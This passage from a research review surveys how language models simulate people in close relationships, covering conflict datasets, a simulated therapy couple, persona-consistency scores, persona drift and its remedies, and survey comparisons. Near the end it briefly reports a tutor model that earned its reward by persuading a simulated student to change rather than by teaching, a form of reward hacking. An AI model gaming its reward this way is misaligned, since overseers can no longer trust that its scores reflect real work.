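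p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}, λ)

If both speakers use the same λ, every term stays the same, and so does the probability of every possible dialogue. Giving the speakers different prompts adds possibilities that a single writer does not have. But the proof shows only what is possible in principle. Mindreaders had all the information that a script writer has, and their dialogues were still about as unnatural as those of ordinary agents. The remaining difference is that each copy is told to be one of the characters and answer turn by turn, which may bring back the speaking style of a chat assistant.

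More recent work keeps the speakers separate and tries to make each better at understanding the other. For example, *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan et al., 2026) adds a module that infers a partner's hidden mental state from their behaviour.

### The same quarrel with two different histories

People who are close quarrel in private, so researchers have few recordings of their quarrels. Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) simulated such quarrels in *Words Like Knives*. Their dataset, the PersonaConflicts Corpus, contains 5,772 dialogues between friends, relatives and romantic partners, some with conflict and some without.

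The researchers showed GPT-4 pairs of profiles from SOTOPIA's 40 characters and asked whether each pair could plausibly be friends, partners or family members. GPT-4 could reject a pairing, for instance if the parent would be younger than the child. This produced 74 relationships, about a third of each kind. The researchers wrote scenarios around the 39 human needs, such as respect, listed in Nonviolent Communication, a theory of conflict resolution. Some scenarios were likely to start a quarrel and others were not.

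GPT-4 then wrote conversations of 10 to 15 turns. For quarrels, its prompt described five kinds of hurtful speech from the same theory: judging someone, comparing them unfavourably with others, denying responsibility, making demands, and saying someone deserves punishment. Each character had to use one kind, subtly, in no more than two turns, and neither could back down. For conversations without conflict, GPT-4 had to write neutral lines that readers could interpret in several ways. In both cases it wrote both speakers' lines at once with access to both profiles, a method Zhou and colleagues call script mode.

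In the last step, GPT-4 read each finished dialogue and wrote two backstories of up to a paragraph each, for a total of 11,544 backstories. One made a chosen character's words easier to excuse, and the other made the same character look worse. In the main example, a mother tells her daughter, "You should spend more time at home with me." This can sound tender if the mother is grieving, but it sounds manipulative if she has always been controlling.

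To measure this effect, the researchers had 91 online workers rate 120 of the conversations. Thirty-six saw only sympathetic backstories and 55 saw only damaging ones, so nobody could compare the two versions. Two workers rated each version of each conversation. The table gives the effect of a damaging backstory, compared with a sympathetic one, as *Cohen's d*. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. All five effects are statistically significant.

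| Readers' rating of the chosen character | Effect of a damaging backstory (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Individual turns are problematic | 0.23 |
| Problematic communicator overall | 0.55 |
| Way of communicating is understandable | −0.61 |
| Intentions towards the other person are good | −0.65 |
| Reader sympathises with the character | −0.92 |

The backstory changed readers' opinions of the person much more than their opinions of any single remark. This is plausible, since many remarks are harmless and an insult is still insulting whoever says it. Shen and colleagues argue that sympathy explains part of the change. In their statistical model, a sympathetic backstory made readers more sympathetic to the character, and more sympathetic readers found the character's communication less problematic. But the experiment varied only the backstory, and the same readers gave both ratings, so they may just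 as well have lost sympathy for a character because the remarks seemed unkind.

Most readers (87.8%) agreed or strongly agreed that the conversations and backstories were believable. One reader was convinced by two siblings who both needed to be right. Another objected that, after such a heated exchange, a character called Gwen could only have meant the last reply sarcastically. The researchers excluded from their later analyses any material that readers did not believe. They did not include any real quarrels, so we cannot tell whether those would have scored higher or lower.

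Because GPT-4 wrote the backstories last, they could not affect what the characters said. The daughter gives the same answers to a grieving mother as to a controlling one. This is a good design for studying readers, since only the backstory differs between the two groups, but it can't show how a shared past changes the way two people talk. After years of being controlled, a real daughter might not argue at all, and a daughter whose mother was grieving might offer to stay in. To test whether a model can simulate this, researchers would have to generate a separate dialogue from each backstory and see whether people who read only the dialogues could match each one to its backstory.

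The effects on readers may also be larger than in everyday life. GPT-4 was prompted to give two extremely different interpretations of each conversation, and it had written the conflict-free dialogues to be ambiguous. Most real relationships have less damning or flattering histories.

### Models that overreact to a backstory

Shen and colleagues then gave the same rating task to GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models rated how problematic each turn was on a four-point scale, first from the turn alone, then from the whole conversation, and then from the conversation with the backstory. The table shows how well the last two sets of ratings matched those of readers who had seen the same backstory. It uses F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy on which 100 is a perfect match.

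| | Sympathetic: conversation only | Sympathetic: with backstory | Damaging: conversation only | Damaging: with backstory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 48.1 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.0 | 46.5 | 45.3 | 37.4 |

Sympathetic backstories did not significantly help any of the models. Damaging ones helped GPT-4o slightly but made Llama and Gemini much worse. Shen and colleagues suggest that these two models may have treated a painful history as an excuse for harsh words, but their own error analysis points the other way. With damaging backstories, both models rated turns as more problematic than people did, by an average of 0.25 points for Llama and 0.10 for Gemini, so they seem to have given the backstory too much weight.

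The prompt may have contributed to this. Its example rated the mother's sentence 4 ("very problematic") if the speaker is controlling and 2 ("not really problematic") if the speaker is grieving. A model that followed this example would change its ratings by two points out of four, whereas the backstory only slightly changed people's ratings of individual turns. The scores would probably have been low in any case, because readers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.44 with damaging backstories and 0.34 with sympathetic ones.

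The models also predicted whether each turn would make the listener feel better, worse or the same. Their predictions were generally too optimistic, and all three overestimated how good the listener would feel when the backstory was sympathetic. Only Gemini's predictions were too pessimistic when the backstory was damaging. A tool with the same optimistic bias that helps couples or families rephrase their messages could easily miss hurtful remarks.

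These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. *CL-bench Life* (2026) provides indirect evidence from more recent models, which had to answer questions about real-life material such as group chats and meeting transcripts. Their most common failure was misinterpreting relevant information they had read. In one case, a model had the whole history between a landlord and a tenant but gave the wrong weight to earlier and later evidence. In another, a model reversed two people's roles in a team and so misread who reported to whom. Similar mistakes would matter in a family history, though judging how a remark would feel to a daughter is a different skill from working out roles in a team.

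### A simulated couple in therapy

A relationship also has habits that a backstory may not capture. In the *demand–withdraw* pattern, one partner criticises and presses for change while the other avoids the subject, goes quiet or becomes defensive, and each reaction makes the other worse. In *Simulating Couple Conflict*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated couple for trainee therapists to practise with, in which Alex makes demands and Jordan withdraws. The couple have come to therapy either because Alex had an affair or because Jordan's depression has become much worse.

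The researchers interviewed two experienced therapists about how sessions unfold and identified six stages:

- **Greeting**, a brief check-in.
- **Problem raising**, when a partner brings up a complaint.
- **Escalation**, when the partners start accusing each other.
- **De-escalation**, when they begin to consider another point of view.
- **Enactment**, when one partner directly tells the other about feelings such as hurt or loneliness.
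- **Wrap-up**, when the therapist closes the session.

They then checked these stages against transcripts of seven real sessions. All seven had problem raising and a wrap-up, five had escalation, and four had de-escalation. The demand–withdraw pattern appeared in five.

A program called the *stage controller* runs the simulation. Each time the therapist responds, a language model uses the recent conversation to identify the session's current stage, and the controller gives Alex and Jordan instructions for that stage. During escalation, Alex uses phrases such as "you always" and brings up old incidents, while Jordan becomes sarcastic or shuts down. They can argue for up to five turns unless the therapist interrupts. During enactment, Alex becomes less critical and Jordan starts to open up. The researchers chose this design partly because instructions given only at the start tend to have less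 effect as a long conversation goes on, which is one cause of persona drift.

Some fixed rules override the model's decision. The couple cannot escalate in the first five turns, but must escalate at the seventh if they are still raising problems and have not yet quarrelled. After two consecutive turns in escalation, the controller moves them to de-escalation. The researchers added this last rule because, in a pilot with five therapists, the quarrel sometimes left no time for the later stages. The rule makes the 15-minute exercise more varied, but because the couple starts to calm down after two turns whatever the therapist says, a trainee could think a poor intervention had worked.

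Twenty-one licensed therapists, with an average of almost 11 years' experience of couples therapy, tested the system. Each spent 15 minutes with this couple and 15 minutes with a simpler version, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both versions had the same voices, avatars and scenarios, but the simpler version's prompt gave each partner only a name and the situation. The therapists rated both versions on a scale from 1 to 5.

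| | With stage controller | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Overall realism | 4.16 | 2.71 |
| Realism of responses to the therapist | 4.11 | 2.86 |
| Presence of the demand–withdraw pattern | 3.30 | 1.46 |
| Likely effectiveness for training novices | 3.95 | 2.62 |

One therapist wrote, "They came in and started fighting, just as they do at home." The difference in realism between the two versions was largest during escalation, at about 1.7 points, compared with 0.7 during the greeting. Chat models are good at greetings, and the simpler couple was probably too polite to have a convincing fight. A separate GPT-4o judge classified Alex as the demanding partner in 74% of turns with the controller and in only one of 151 turns without it. The simpler version's prompt never told Alex to be demanding, so a low figure was expected, but it shows how rarely the model played a demanding partner without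 being told to, even in a couple dealing with an affair.

The more realistic couple was also slightly less consistent. GPT-4o detected no contradiction with earlier statements in 87.9% of turns with the controller, compared with 93.7% in the simpler version. Wang and colleagues explain that a character with a definite role and changing instructions makes more commitments than a bland one, so it has more chances to contradict itself.

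The experiment shows that the complete system is more convincing than a minimal prompt, but not which part makes the difference. The complete system gave Alex and Jordan both the controller and detailed role descriptions. The researchers would have needed a third version, with the role descriptions but without the controller, to find out how much the six stages contribute. A single paragraph describing one partner as demanding and the other as withdrawn might have produced much of the improvement.

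### What ratings by readers and clinicians can show

Ratings are most useful for comparing two versions of a simulation under the same conditions. Each therapist rated both couples without knowing which was which, so differences in how generous the therapists were cannot explain the result. Readers can also point out specific faults, as the one who objected to Gwen's reply did. Experts such as experienced couples therapists, who have seen many real couples fight, notice problems that other people miss.

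But expert opinion is less independent when experts also supplied the design. Two therapists described the stages of a session, the researchers built a couple that follows them, and other therapists recognised the result. Therapists also study the demand–withdraw pattern, so a couple who display it clearly may seem more realistic to them than one whose troubles fit no theory. Similarly, in *ConflictLens*, Chun, Zhang and Xia (2025) interviewed three relationship experts to design a tool for practising romantic arguments, and the same three experts then found its dialogues realistic. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not confirm whether the dialogues reflect real communication.

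Models can also be rated as highly believable while behaving in obviously different ways from people. Zhou and colleagues (2023) had people play SOTOPIA characters in the 20 scenarios that were hardest for GPT-4, either with each other or with GPT-4 as their partner. GPT-4 scored 9.25 out of 10 for believability, and the people scored 9.10 to 9.15. But GPT-4 averaged 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for the people, and always restated what its partner had said before answering. With a target price of $454, it sometimes opened by offering exactly that, while a human buyer started at $400. People also achieved their characters' goals better, scoring about 6 out of 10 compared with GPT-4's 4.85.

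The believability scores in that comparison came from GPT-4 itself, which is a weak judge. When people played the characters, its scores correlated at only 0.27 with human judges' scores. However, the researchers report that human ratings of the same conversations showed similar trends. The rating instructions partly explain this, because judges rate whether a character behaves naturally and in keeping with its profile, and a polite 45-word answer can do both. The difference from a human answer is obvious only to someone who knows how long people's answers usually are.

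Researchers rely heavily on judgements of whether simulated output is believable. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers on social simulation and found that 15 validated their results only by subjective judgement. In some cases this meant asking a language model whether its own output was believable. Researchers who carefully compared simulated and human data numerically often quickly found that the two were much less alike than they had seemed. Hullman and colleagues describe studies that treat readers' failure to tell simulated from human data as evidence that a simulation is valid.

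One alternative is to train software to find the differences that readers miss. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) uses a classifier trained on 200,000 examples to distinguish human social media discussions from generated ones. The harder a simulated discussion is to detect, the more realistic the researchers consider it. The obvious obstacle to doing this for close relationships is the lack of human examples. Collections of real messages such as REALTALK can provide some. *RELATE-Sim* (2025) instead tries to predict how relationships develop over the long term.

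Some errors appear only across many conversations, so even a perfect judge of individual conversations would miss them. For example, simulated psychiatric patients had nearly uniform symptoms, and 94% of the scripted sales negotiations ended in a deal.

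## Automatic tests of whether a simulated person stays consistent

Readers can judge a few dozen conversations, but a simulation project may produce thousands. Software can check whether each line contradicts the persona or something the simulated person said earlier, which is simpler than judging whether the conversation is plausible. Researchers use such tests to catch simulated patients whose depression lifts after a few minutes of therapy, or simulated students whose attention problems fade during a chat with a friend.

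### Three consistency scores

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines three scores for the lines r₁ to r_T that a simulated person speaks in a conversation. Each score relies on an LLM judge, J, which compares two pieces of text and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not.

*Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that fit the persona P. The judge sees each line without the rest of the conversation.

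C(prompt-to-line) = (1/T) × Σ J(P, r_t), summed over t = 1 to T

*Line-to-line consistency* is the share of a speaker's lines, from the second onwards, that contradict none of that speaker's earlier lines. The formula takes the minimum, so a single contradiction gives a line a score of 0. The judge does not receive the persona.

C(line-to-line) = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(r_i, r_t), with the minimum over all i < t, summed over t = 2 to T

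*Question-and-answer consistency* uses K questions about the persona, each with a correct answer a_k. The simulated person answers all of them at every turn t, giving answers â_(t,k).

C(Q&A) = (1/(TK)) × Σ Σ J(a_k, â_(t,k)), summed over all turns and questions

Suppose a persona describes a baker who gets up at four and dislikes parties. It contains no information about siblings. The baker speaks five lines in one conversation.

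| The baker's lines | Fits the persona | Fits all earlier lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Sorry, I'm yawning. I've been up since four." | 1 | – |
| 2. "My two brothers tease me about my bedtime." | 1 | 1 |
| 3. "I'd rather bake a cake than go to a party." | 1 | 1 |
| 4. "I'm an only child, so our house was quiet." | 1 | 0 |
| 5. "At least the shop is shut on Mondays." | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 5/5 = 1.0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

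Neither claim about siblings contradicts the persona, so prompt-to-line consistency is perfect. Only the line-to-line score detects the contradiction. If line 5 mentioned the brothers again, it would contradict line 4, and the score would fall to 0.5. Question-and-answer consistency would probably miss the contradiction too, because the judge bases its questions on the persona, which doesn't mention siblings. A longer backstory would help, since it specifies more facts in advance.

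The question-and-answer score can also miss inconsistency. In Abdulhai and colleagues' version, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions, and the model answers them with both the persona and the conversation in its prompt. The model can therefore copy the right answers from the persona even if it has been acting out of character for twenty turns.

### How consistent the models were

Abdulhai and colleagues tested three small instruction-tuned models in three roles: a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient with a condition such as depression or grief. The conversations were 10, 20, 40 or 60 lines long and totalled about 39,000 lines. The prompts told the models to stay in role, and the researchers regenerated lines in which a model dropped its role, so the scores measure the inconsistency that remained after ordinary precautions. They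 later ran two larger models on a sample of 30 conversations. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency.

| | Chat partner | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The larger models almost never broke character as chat partners or students, but they were no better than the small ones at playing patients. This fits the idea that assistant training makes people in distress hard to simulate, because a more capable model would still tend to be cheerful and cooperative.

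Line-to-line consistency was mostly higher, often above 0.9. In longer conversations, Llama-8B and Mistral fitted their personas less well, yet their line-to-line scores rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that lines which depart from the persona tend to agree with each other. If a depressed patient turns cheerful at line 10 and stays cheerful until line 60, most of the patient's lines agree with each other. The formula should still count the clash with the gloomy opening lines, but the judge is told to flag only clear conflicts and may not treat a change of mood as one.

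The scores are useful only if the judge, Llama-3.1-70B, flags contradictions where people do. The researchers had people rate 75 lines for consistency on a six-point scale, then reduced the ratings to "consistent" or "inconsistent". They measured agreement as a percentage and as *Fleiss' kappa*, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures in the paper's text differ from those in its tables, and the paper doesn't explain why.

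| | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and people, agreement | 76.73% | 80.03% |
| Judge and people, kappa | 0.400 | 0.552 |
| People with each other, agreement | 69.16% | 72.91% |
| People with each other, kappa | 0.063 | 0.303 |

On both sets of figures, the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Abdulhai and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge is reliable. It also shows that people don't firmly agree on what counts as consistent, so matching their decisions is limited evidence that any judge is reliable. The averages also combine very different results. For chat partners, the judge matched people on 94% of line-to-line decisions but on only about half of the question-and-answer ones.

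### Training a simulator to stay in character

Better prompts had not solved the problem, so Abdulhai and colleagues used *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model to produce more of what earns a reward. Llama-8B played the simulated person in whole conversations, the judge scored how well each line matched the persona, and that score was the reward. The percentage gains are relative to the starting score.

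| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

The student improved the least because it started with the highest score. After training, fewer than 1% of the student's lines were inconsistent, compared with about 10% of the patient's. The improvement also lasted through 60-line conversations, in which trained patients scored 0.877 and untrained ones 0.571.

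A simpler method, training the model to predict the next line of the generated dialogues, worked just as well for simulated chat partners (0.980). It did not change how consistent simulated students were, and it made simulated patients less consistent (0.561), probably because the model learned to imitate the many patients in those dialogues who had stepped out of character.

The same judge supplied the rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what that judge scores highly, though the researchers report that human ratings of ten dialogues also showed improvements. They also had GPT-4o-mini rate ten conversations per role from the trained models. Simulated patients scored 40% for adaptivity and 50% for coherence, compared with 72% and 96% for chat partners. Without the same ratings for the untrained model, it is unclear whether training made the patients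 rigid or they already adapted poorly.

### Persona drift and fading attention

*Persona drift* is a gradual departure from the assigned persona as a conversation gets longer, but it doesn't happen in every conversation. As conversations grew from 10 to 60 lines, the untrained Llama-8B's score fell from 0.74 to 0.57 when it played a patient, stayed at about 0.83 when it played a student, and rose from 0.49 to 0.71 when it played a chat partner. Length alone therefore can't explain drift.

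An early explanation for drift was that the model pays less and less attention to its instructions. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a Llama 2 chat model an instruction each, such as to reply in French or to be joyful, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To measure drift, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and used a short program to check the reply, for example by detecting French. Across 200 pairs of instructions, the models followed their own instruction significantly less by the eighth round. They also increasingly followed their partner's instruction, which they could only pick up from the way the partner talked.

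To generate each token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, called *attention*, and the weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues tracked π, the share of attention that goes to the instruction. It stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. The partner's words seem to affect the share more than length alone, because if length were the only cause, the share would also have fallen steadily within each reply.

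The proposed remedy, *split-softmax*, replaces π, the instruction's share of the attention, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to compensate. If π is 10% and k is 0.5, the instruction's share rises to about 32%. The method made the model more stable but lowered its score on a general knowledge test, and stronger settings lowered the score further. For the same loss of accuracy, it did at least as well overall as repeating the instruction before the partner's messages, although repetition worked better late in the conversation.

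Li and colleagues present fading attention as a hypothesis, since they showed only that it occurs alongside drift. They measured drift mainly in a 70-billion-parameter model and attention in a 7-billion-parameter one. Most of their instructions were easy to check automatically, such as replying in French or using a set answer format, and these are easier to keep following than a persona such as a proud, short-tempered retired teacher.

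### The pull of the assistant character

Chat models also have a default character, the helpful assistant, and may slip back into it while playing someone else. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open-weight models. They had each model play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing text, and averaged them for each role. The roles differed most along a direction with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and hermits at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end.

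Lu and colleagues define the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation across the roles. The characters least like the assistant included fools, zealots and narcissists, and the least assistant-like traits included pettiness, sarcasm and flippancy. People often show these traits in family quarrels, which may help to explain why chat models play selfish characters badly.

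Moving a model's activations along this axis changes how fully it takes on a role. When Qwen was asked its name while playing a software debugger, its answers normally identified it as Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, its answers identified it as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push produced C-17, a coder who prays to the god of the code. The method could help keep a simulated person in role, but the right strength depends on the model.

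Lu and colleagues mainly studied the opposite drift, in which a model stops behaving like an assistant. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models close to the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI pulled them away. A model's position depended mostly on the latest message. Requests for practical help kept it in the assistant role, and emotional disclosures moved it out. If the same is true of a model that plays a patient, a therapist's calm, practical questions could draw it back towards the assistant, while a distressed partner might help it stay in character. This is a guess, because Lu and colleagues measured only the models replying as assistants, not the models playing the distressed users.

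Their remedy, *activation capping*, sets a limit on how far a model can move away from the assistant end. If *h* is the activation, *v* the axis and τ the limit, the method replaces *h* with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

This leaves *h* unchanged when its position on the axis, ⟨h, v⟩, is above τ, and otherwise raises that position to τ. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious persona, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. To simulate people, the cap would have to work in the opposite direction and stop the model from becoming too much like the assistant. Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula would do this, but the experiments on harmful replies were not a test of how well it would keep a simulated patient in role.

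### Copying the other speaker

Li and colleagues found that their models picked up their partner's instruction, which suggests that imitation is another cause. *SPASM* gives an example of *echoing*, in which one speaker takes over the other's role. A client who feels overwhelmed by financial planning asks an adviser for help, then on their next turn asks the adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" By the end, the client is offering emotional support and the adviser is thanking them for it.

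Part of the problem may be how software presents the conversation to each model. Chat models learn from transcripts that label one party "user" and the other "assistant". When two models share a transcript, those labels can be wrong for one of them, so a model may treat its partner's words as its own. SPASM stores who said what under neutral names and relabels the transcript before each turn, marking the lines of the model about to speak as "self" and the other's as "partner", without changing the words or their order.

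The researchers tested this on all nine pairings of three models. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary transcript, depending on the pairing, and in none with the relabelled transcript. An LLM judge still reported echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, so anyone relying on the judge alone would have concluded that the problem remained.

Relabelling did less for drift in general. At intervals during the conversation, the researchers asked the simulated client three questions about their values, their way of coping with stress and their motivation. They converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the answer from before the conversation started:

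Drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(A_t))

Here E(A₀) and E(A_t) are the embeddings of the first and current answers, and a drift of 0 means they point in the same direction. Relabelling reduced drift by 0.006 to 0.042. The clearest improvement was in GPT-4o-mini's answers about coping with stress, while the change in motivation for DeepSeek was not statistically significant. The measure compares each answer with the model's own first answer, so a client who misrepresents the persona from the start and never changes would score perfectly.

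Even with correct labels, a partner can influence how a model talks. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation tended to settle into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, they usually became more alike. Measured by embeddings, their final turns were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself.

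The influence was often one-sided. On a scale from 0 (a model ends up where it does when debating itself) to 1 (it ends up where its partner does), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Models paired with Claude Haiku started to comment on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku often does. Some models also drifted from the positions that the researchers had assigned them. Several became more neutral, and GPT models told to oppose a proposal came to support it more, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

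The choice of models can therefore affect how well a persona lasts. If one model plays both estranged siblings, Ruth and Daniel, they may both slide into that model's usual style, while if two models play them, the more easily influenced model may start to sound like the other. A researcher who tests a persona with only one partner model would miss both effects.

### Reminders during the conversation

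Many researchers use commercial models and cannot access their activations, so they can only change the prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of changing the prompt in 1,200 conversations with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with moderate or severe symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models acting as judges rated the student on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54.

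The researchers tried three interventions: repeating the full persona, adding a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, and having another model write an instruction about the particular symptoms that had faded. They used the first two either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved far enough from its starting point, and the tailored instruction only when the score had moved that far. Each message stayed in the context only for the student's next reply. The last column shows how much each intervention slowed the decline from turn 8 onwards, the first point at which it could have an effect.

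| | Symptom score after 4 turns | After 28 turns | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

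Without intervention, the student lost almost three-quarters of the symptom score within 28 turns, so drift is still a serious problem in 2026 models. All the interventions slowed the drift but did not stop it. Even with tailored instructions, the score fell by almost 8 points, mostly before the first instruction could take effect. Intervening only after drift appeared worked no better overall than intervening on a schedule, which is much simpler to set up.

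The 87% figure probably overstates the advantage of tailored instructions. The model that wrote them was given the student's ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so its instructions may have prompted the simulated student to display those symptoms without making the character more convincing in other ways. The study also has no human comparison, and real students with ADHD might show fewer symptoms as a chat goes on because they have already described their day. As Leins and colleagues put it, "stability is not validity", since an intervention can preserve an inaccurate character as well as an accurate one.

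### Personality questionnaires and actual behaviour

An easier test is to give the simulated person a personality questionnaire. In *PersonaLLM* (2024), Jiang and colleagues assigned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 different combinations of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each simulated person then filled in a 44-item questionnaire and wrote a personal story. Their scores closely matched the assigned traits, and human readers could identify some of the traits from the stories with up to 80% accuracy.

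The questionnaire result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model told that it is extraverted can answer correctly by predicting that an extravert would agree with a statement about being outgoing, without behaving like one. Ruth could strongly agree that she loses her temper easily and then forgive Daniel two minutes into their phone call.

Later studies compared models' questionnaire answers about themselves with their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) used one task to measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what others say, and another to measure risk-taking. More agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic, and people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, these links were weak or absent. The researchers then used three established prompting methods to give the models agreeable or self-regulated personas. The personas changed the questionnaire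 answers as intended but had little or no consistent effect on behaviour.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour by turning individual statements into matching scenarios, which people checked. This addresses the possible objection that a broad trait is a poor guide to a single task, even in people. Across 25 models and four traits, the answers still predicted behaviour poorly, and often didn't even show which models would display more of a trait than others. The study measured the models' own tendencies without assigned personas, so it provides only indirect evidence about simulated people.

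*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that models' self-reports match their behaviour only under some conditions. It starts with a favourable case, in which a model answers detailed questions about a specific behaviour and then does the task in the same session. It then tests broad Big Five questions, separate sessions and assigned personas. A model that can still see its own answers may act to match them, so a good result within one session is weak evidence that a persona's questionnaire answers will predict its behaviour in a new conversation.

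A similar gap can appear within one conversation. Leins and colleagues describe earlier experiments by their group in which simulated people kept answering direct questions in persona while their spontaneous behaviour drifted away from it. SPASM's drift measure and the question-and-answer score both rely on direct questions, so they could miss such drift. A questionnaire can confirm that a model has understood its persona, but a researcher has to score what Ruth says to Daniel to find out whether she stays short-tempered.

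### When a contradiction is realistic

All these measures count change as an error. Real people change their minds, forget what they said and present themselves differently to different people, as the recorded human chats in REALTALK also show. A simulated person who never does any of this may be less faithful to human behaviour than one who sometimes does.

Abdulhai and colleagues' consistency score cannot distinguish a change that the conversation justifies from a model slipping out of character, as one of their own examples shows. Henry, a 47-year-old construction manager, hides his feelings behind humour and thinks talking about them is a waste of time. He starts by dismissing "therapy-nonsense" and says he wants to discuss work, but the therapist keeps gently asking what he is worried about. In his fifth line, Henry admits he is afraid people will find out he is "not as put together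 as I pretend to be". The judge marked this line as inconsistent with the persona, which lowered his score to 0.8. A therapist might call the admission the most important moment of the session, but it may also have come too soon, since simulated clients often open up much faster than real ones. Training that rewards a perfect score discourages justified changes as well as slips.

Abdulhai and colleagues accept the objection, writing that their method rests on a "narrow and static interpretation of identity" and may penalise justified changes of tone or opinion, especially in counselling and open-ended conversation. They plan to allow for characters who develop and adapt to the situation. They also warn against treating consistent personas as faithful representations of real populations. They argue for consistency on practical grounds. In earlier work on AI tutors, a teacher model could easily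 persuade a simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, so it earned its reward without learning to teach the student it had been given.

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, measured consistency against real people instead of a written persona. They trained classifiers on recordings of court hearings, school board meetings and council meetings to recognise how each participant talks. They then simulated the meetings and compared the share of each simulated speaker's remarks that the classifier identified as that person's in the first and last tenth of the meeting. When they gave the model GPT-OSS-120B only a written prompt, this share changed by 0.06, and the classifiers identified 26% of its remarks overall as the right person's. A version trained on the transcripts, with labels for actions such as proposing a motion, was less steady, with a change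 of 0.14, but sounded more like the real people, with 53% of its remarks identified as the right person's.

Human conversations could also provide a better target than a score of 1.0. Abdulhai and colleagues scored only generated dialogue, so their results do not show how often real patients would appear to contradict written descriptions of themselves. Researchers could write a persona for each patient in recorded therapy sessions, run the same judge on the transcripts, and train simulated patients to match the rate and timing of the changes it finds.

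## Comparisons with survey answers from real populations

A simulated person can stay in character and still express opinions that few real people hold. To check for this, researchers take a survey that real people have answered, write a persona for each respondent, and have a model answer the same questions in the role of each persona. Models often reproduce the direction of a difference between groups, and sometimes the average answer. They do much worse at reproducing how much people's answers vary and how one person's answers to different questions are related.

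### What a matching average can hide

Suppose six people rate two statements, one favouring higher taxes on the rich and the other favouring more immigration, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first three people vote for one party and the last three for another. A model then rates the same statements while playing each person in turn.

| | The six answers | Average | Standard deviation | Gap between parties |
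|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, real | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1.29 | 2.0 |
| Taxes, simulated | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.0 | 0.82 | 1.33 |
| Immigration, real | 2, 4, 3, 3, 1, 5 | 3.0 | 1.29 | 0 |
| Immigration, simulated | 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3.0 | 0.82 | 1.33 |

The simulation matches both averages exactly, but no simulated person chooses 1 or 5, so the answers vary too little. The correlation between answers to the two questions is 0.30 for the real people and 0.75 for the simulated ones. The simulated parties also disagree about immigration, although the real ones do not.

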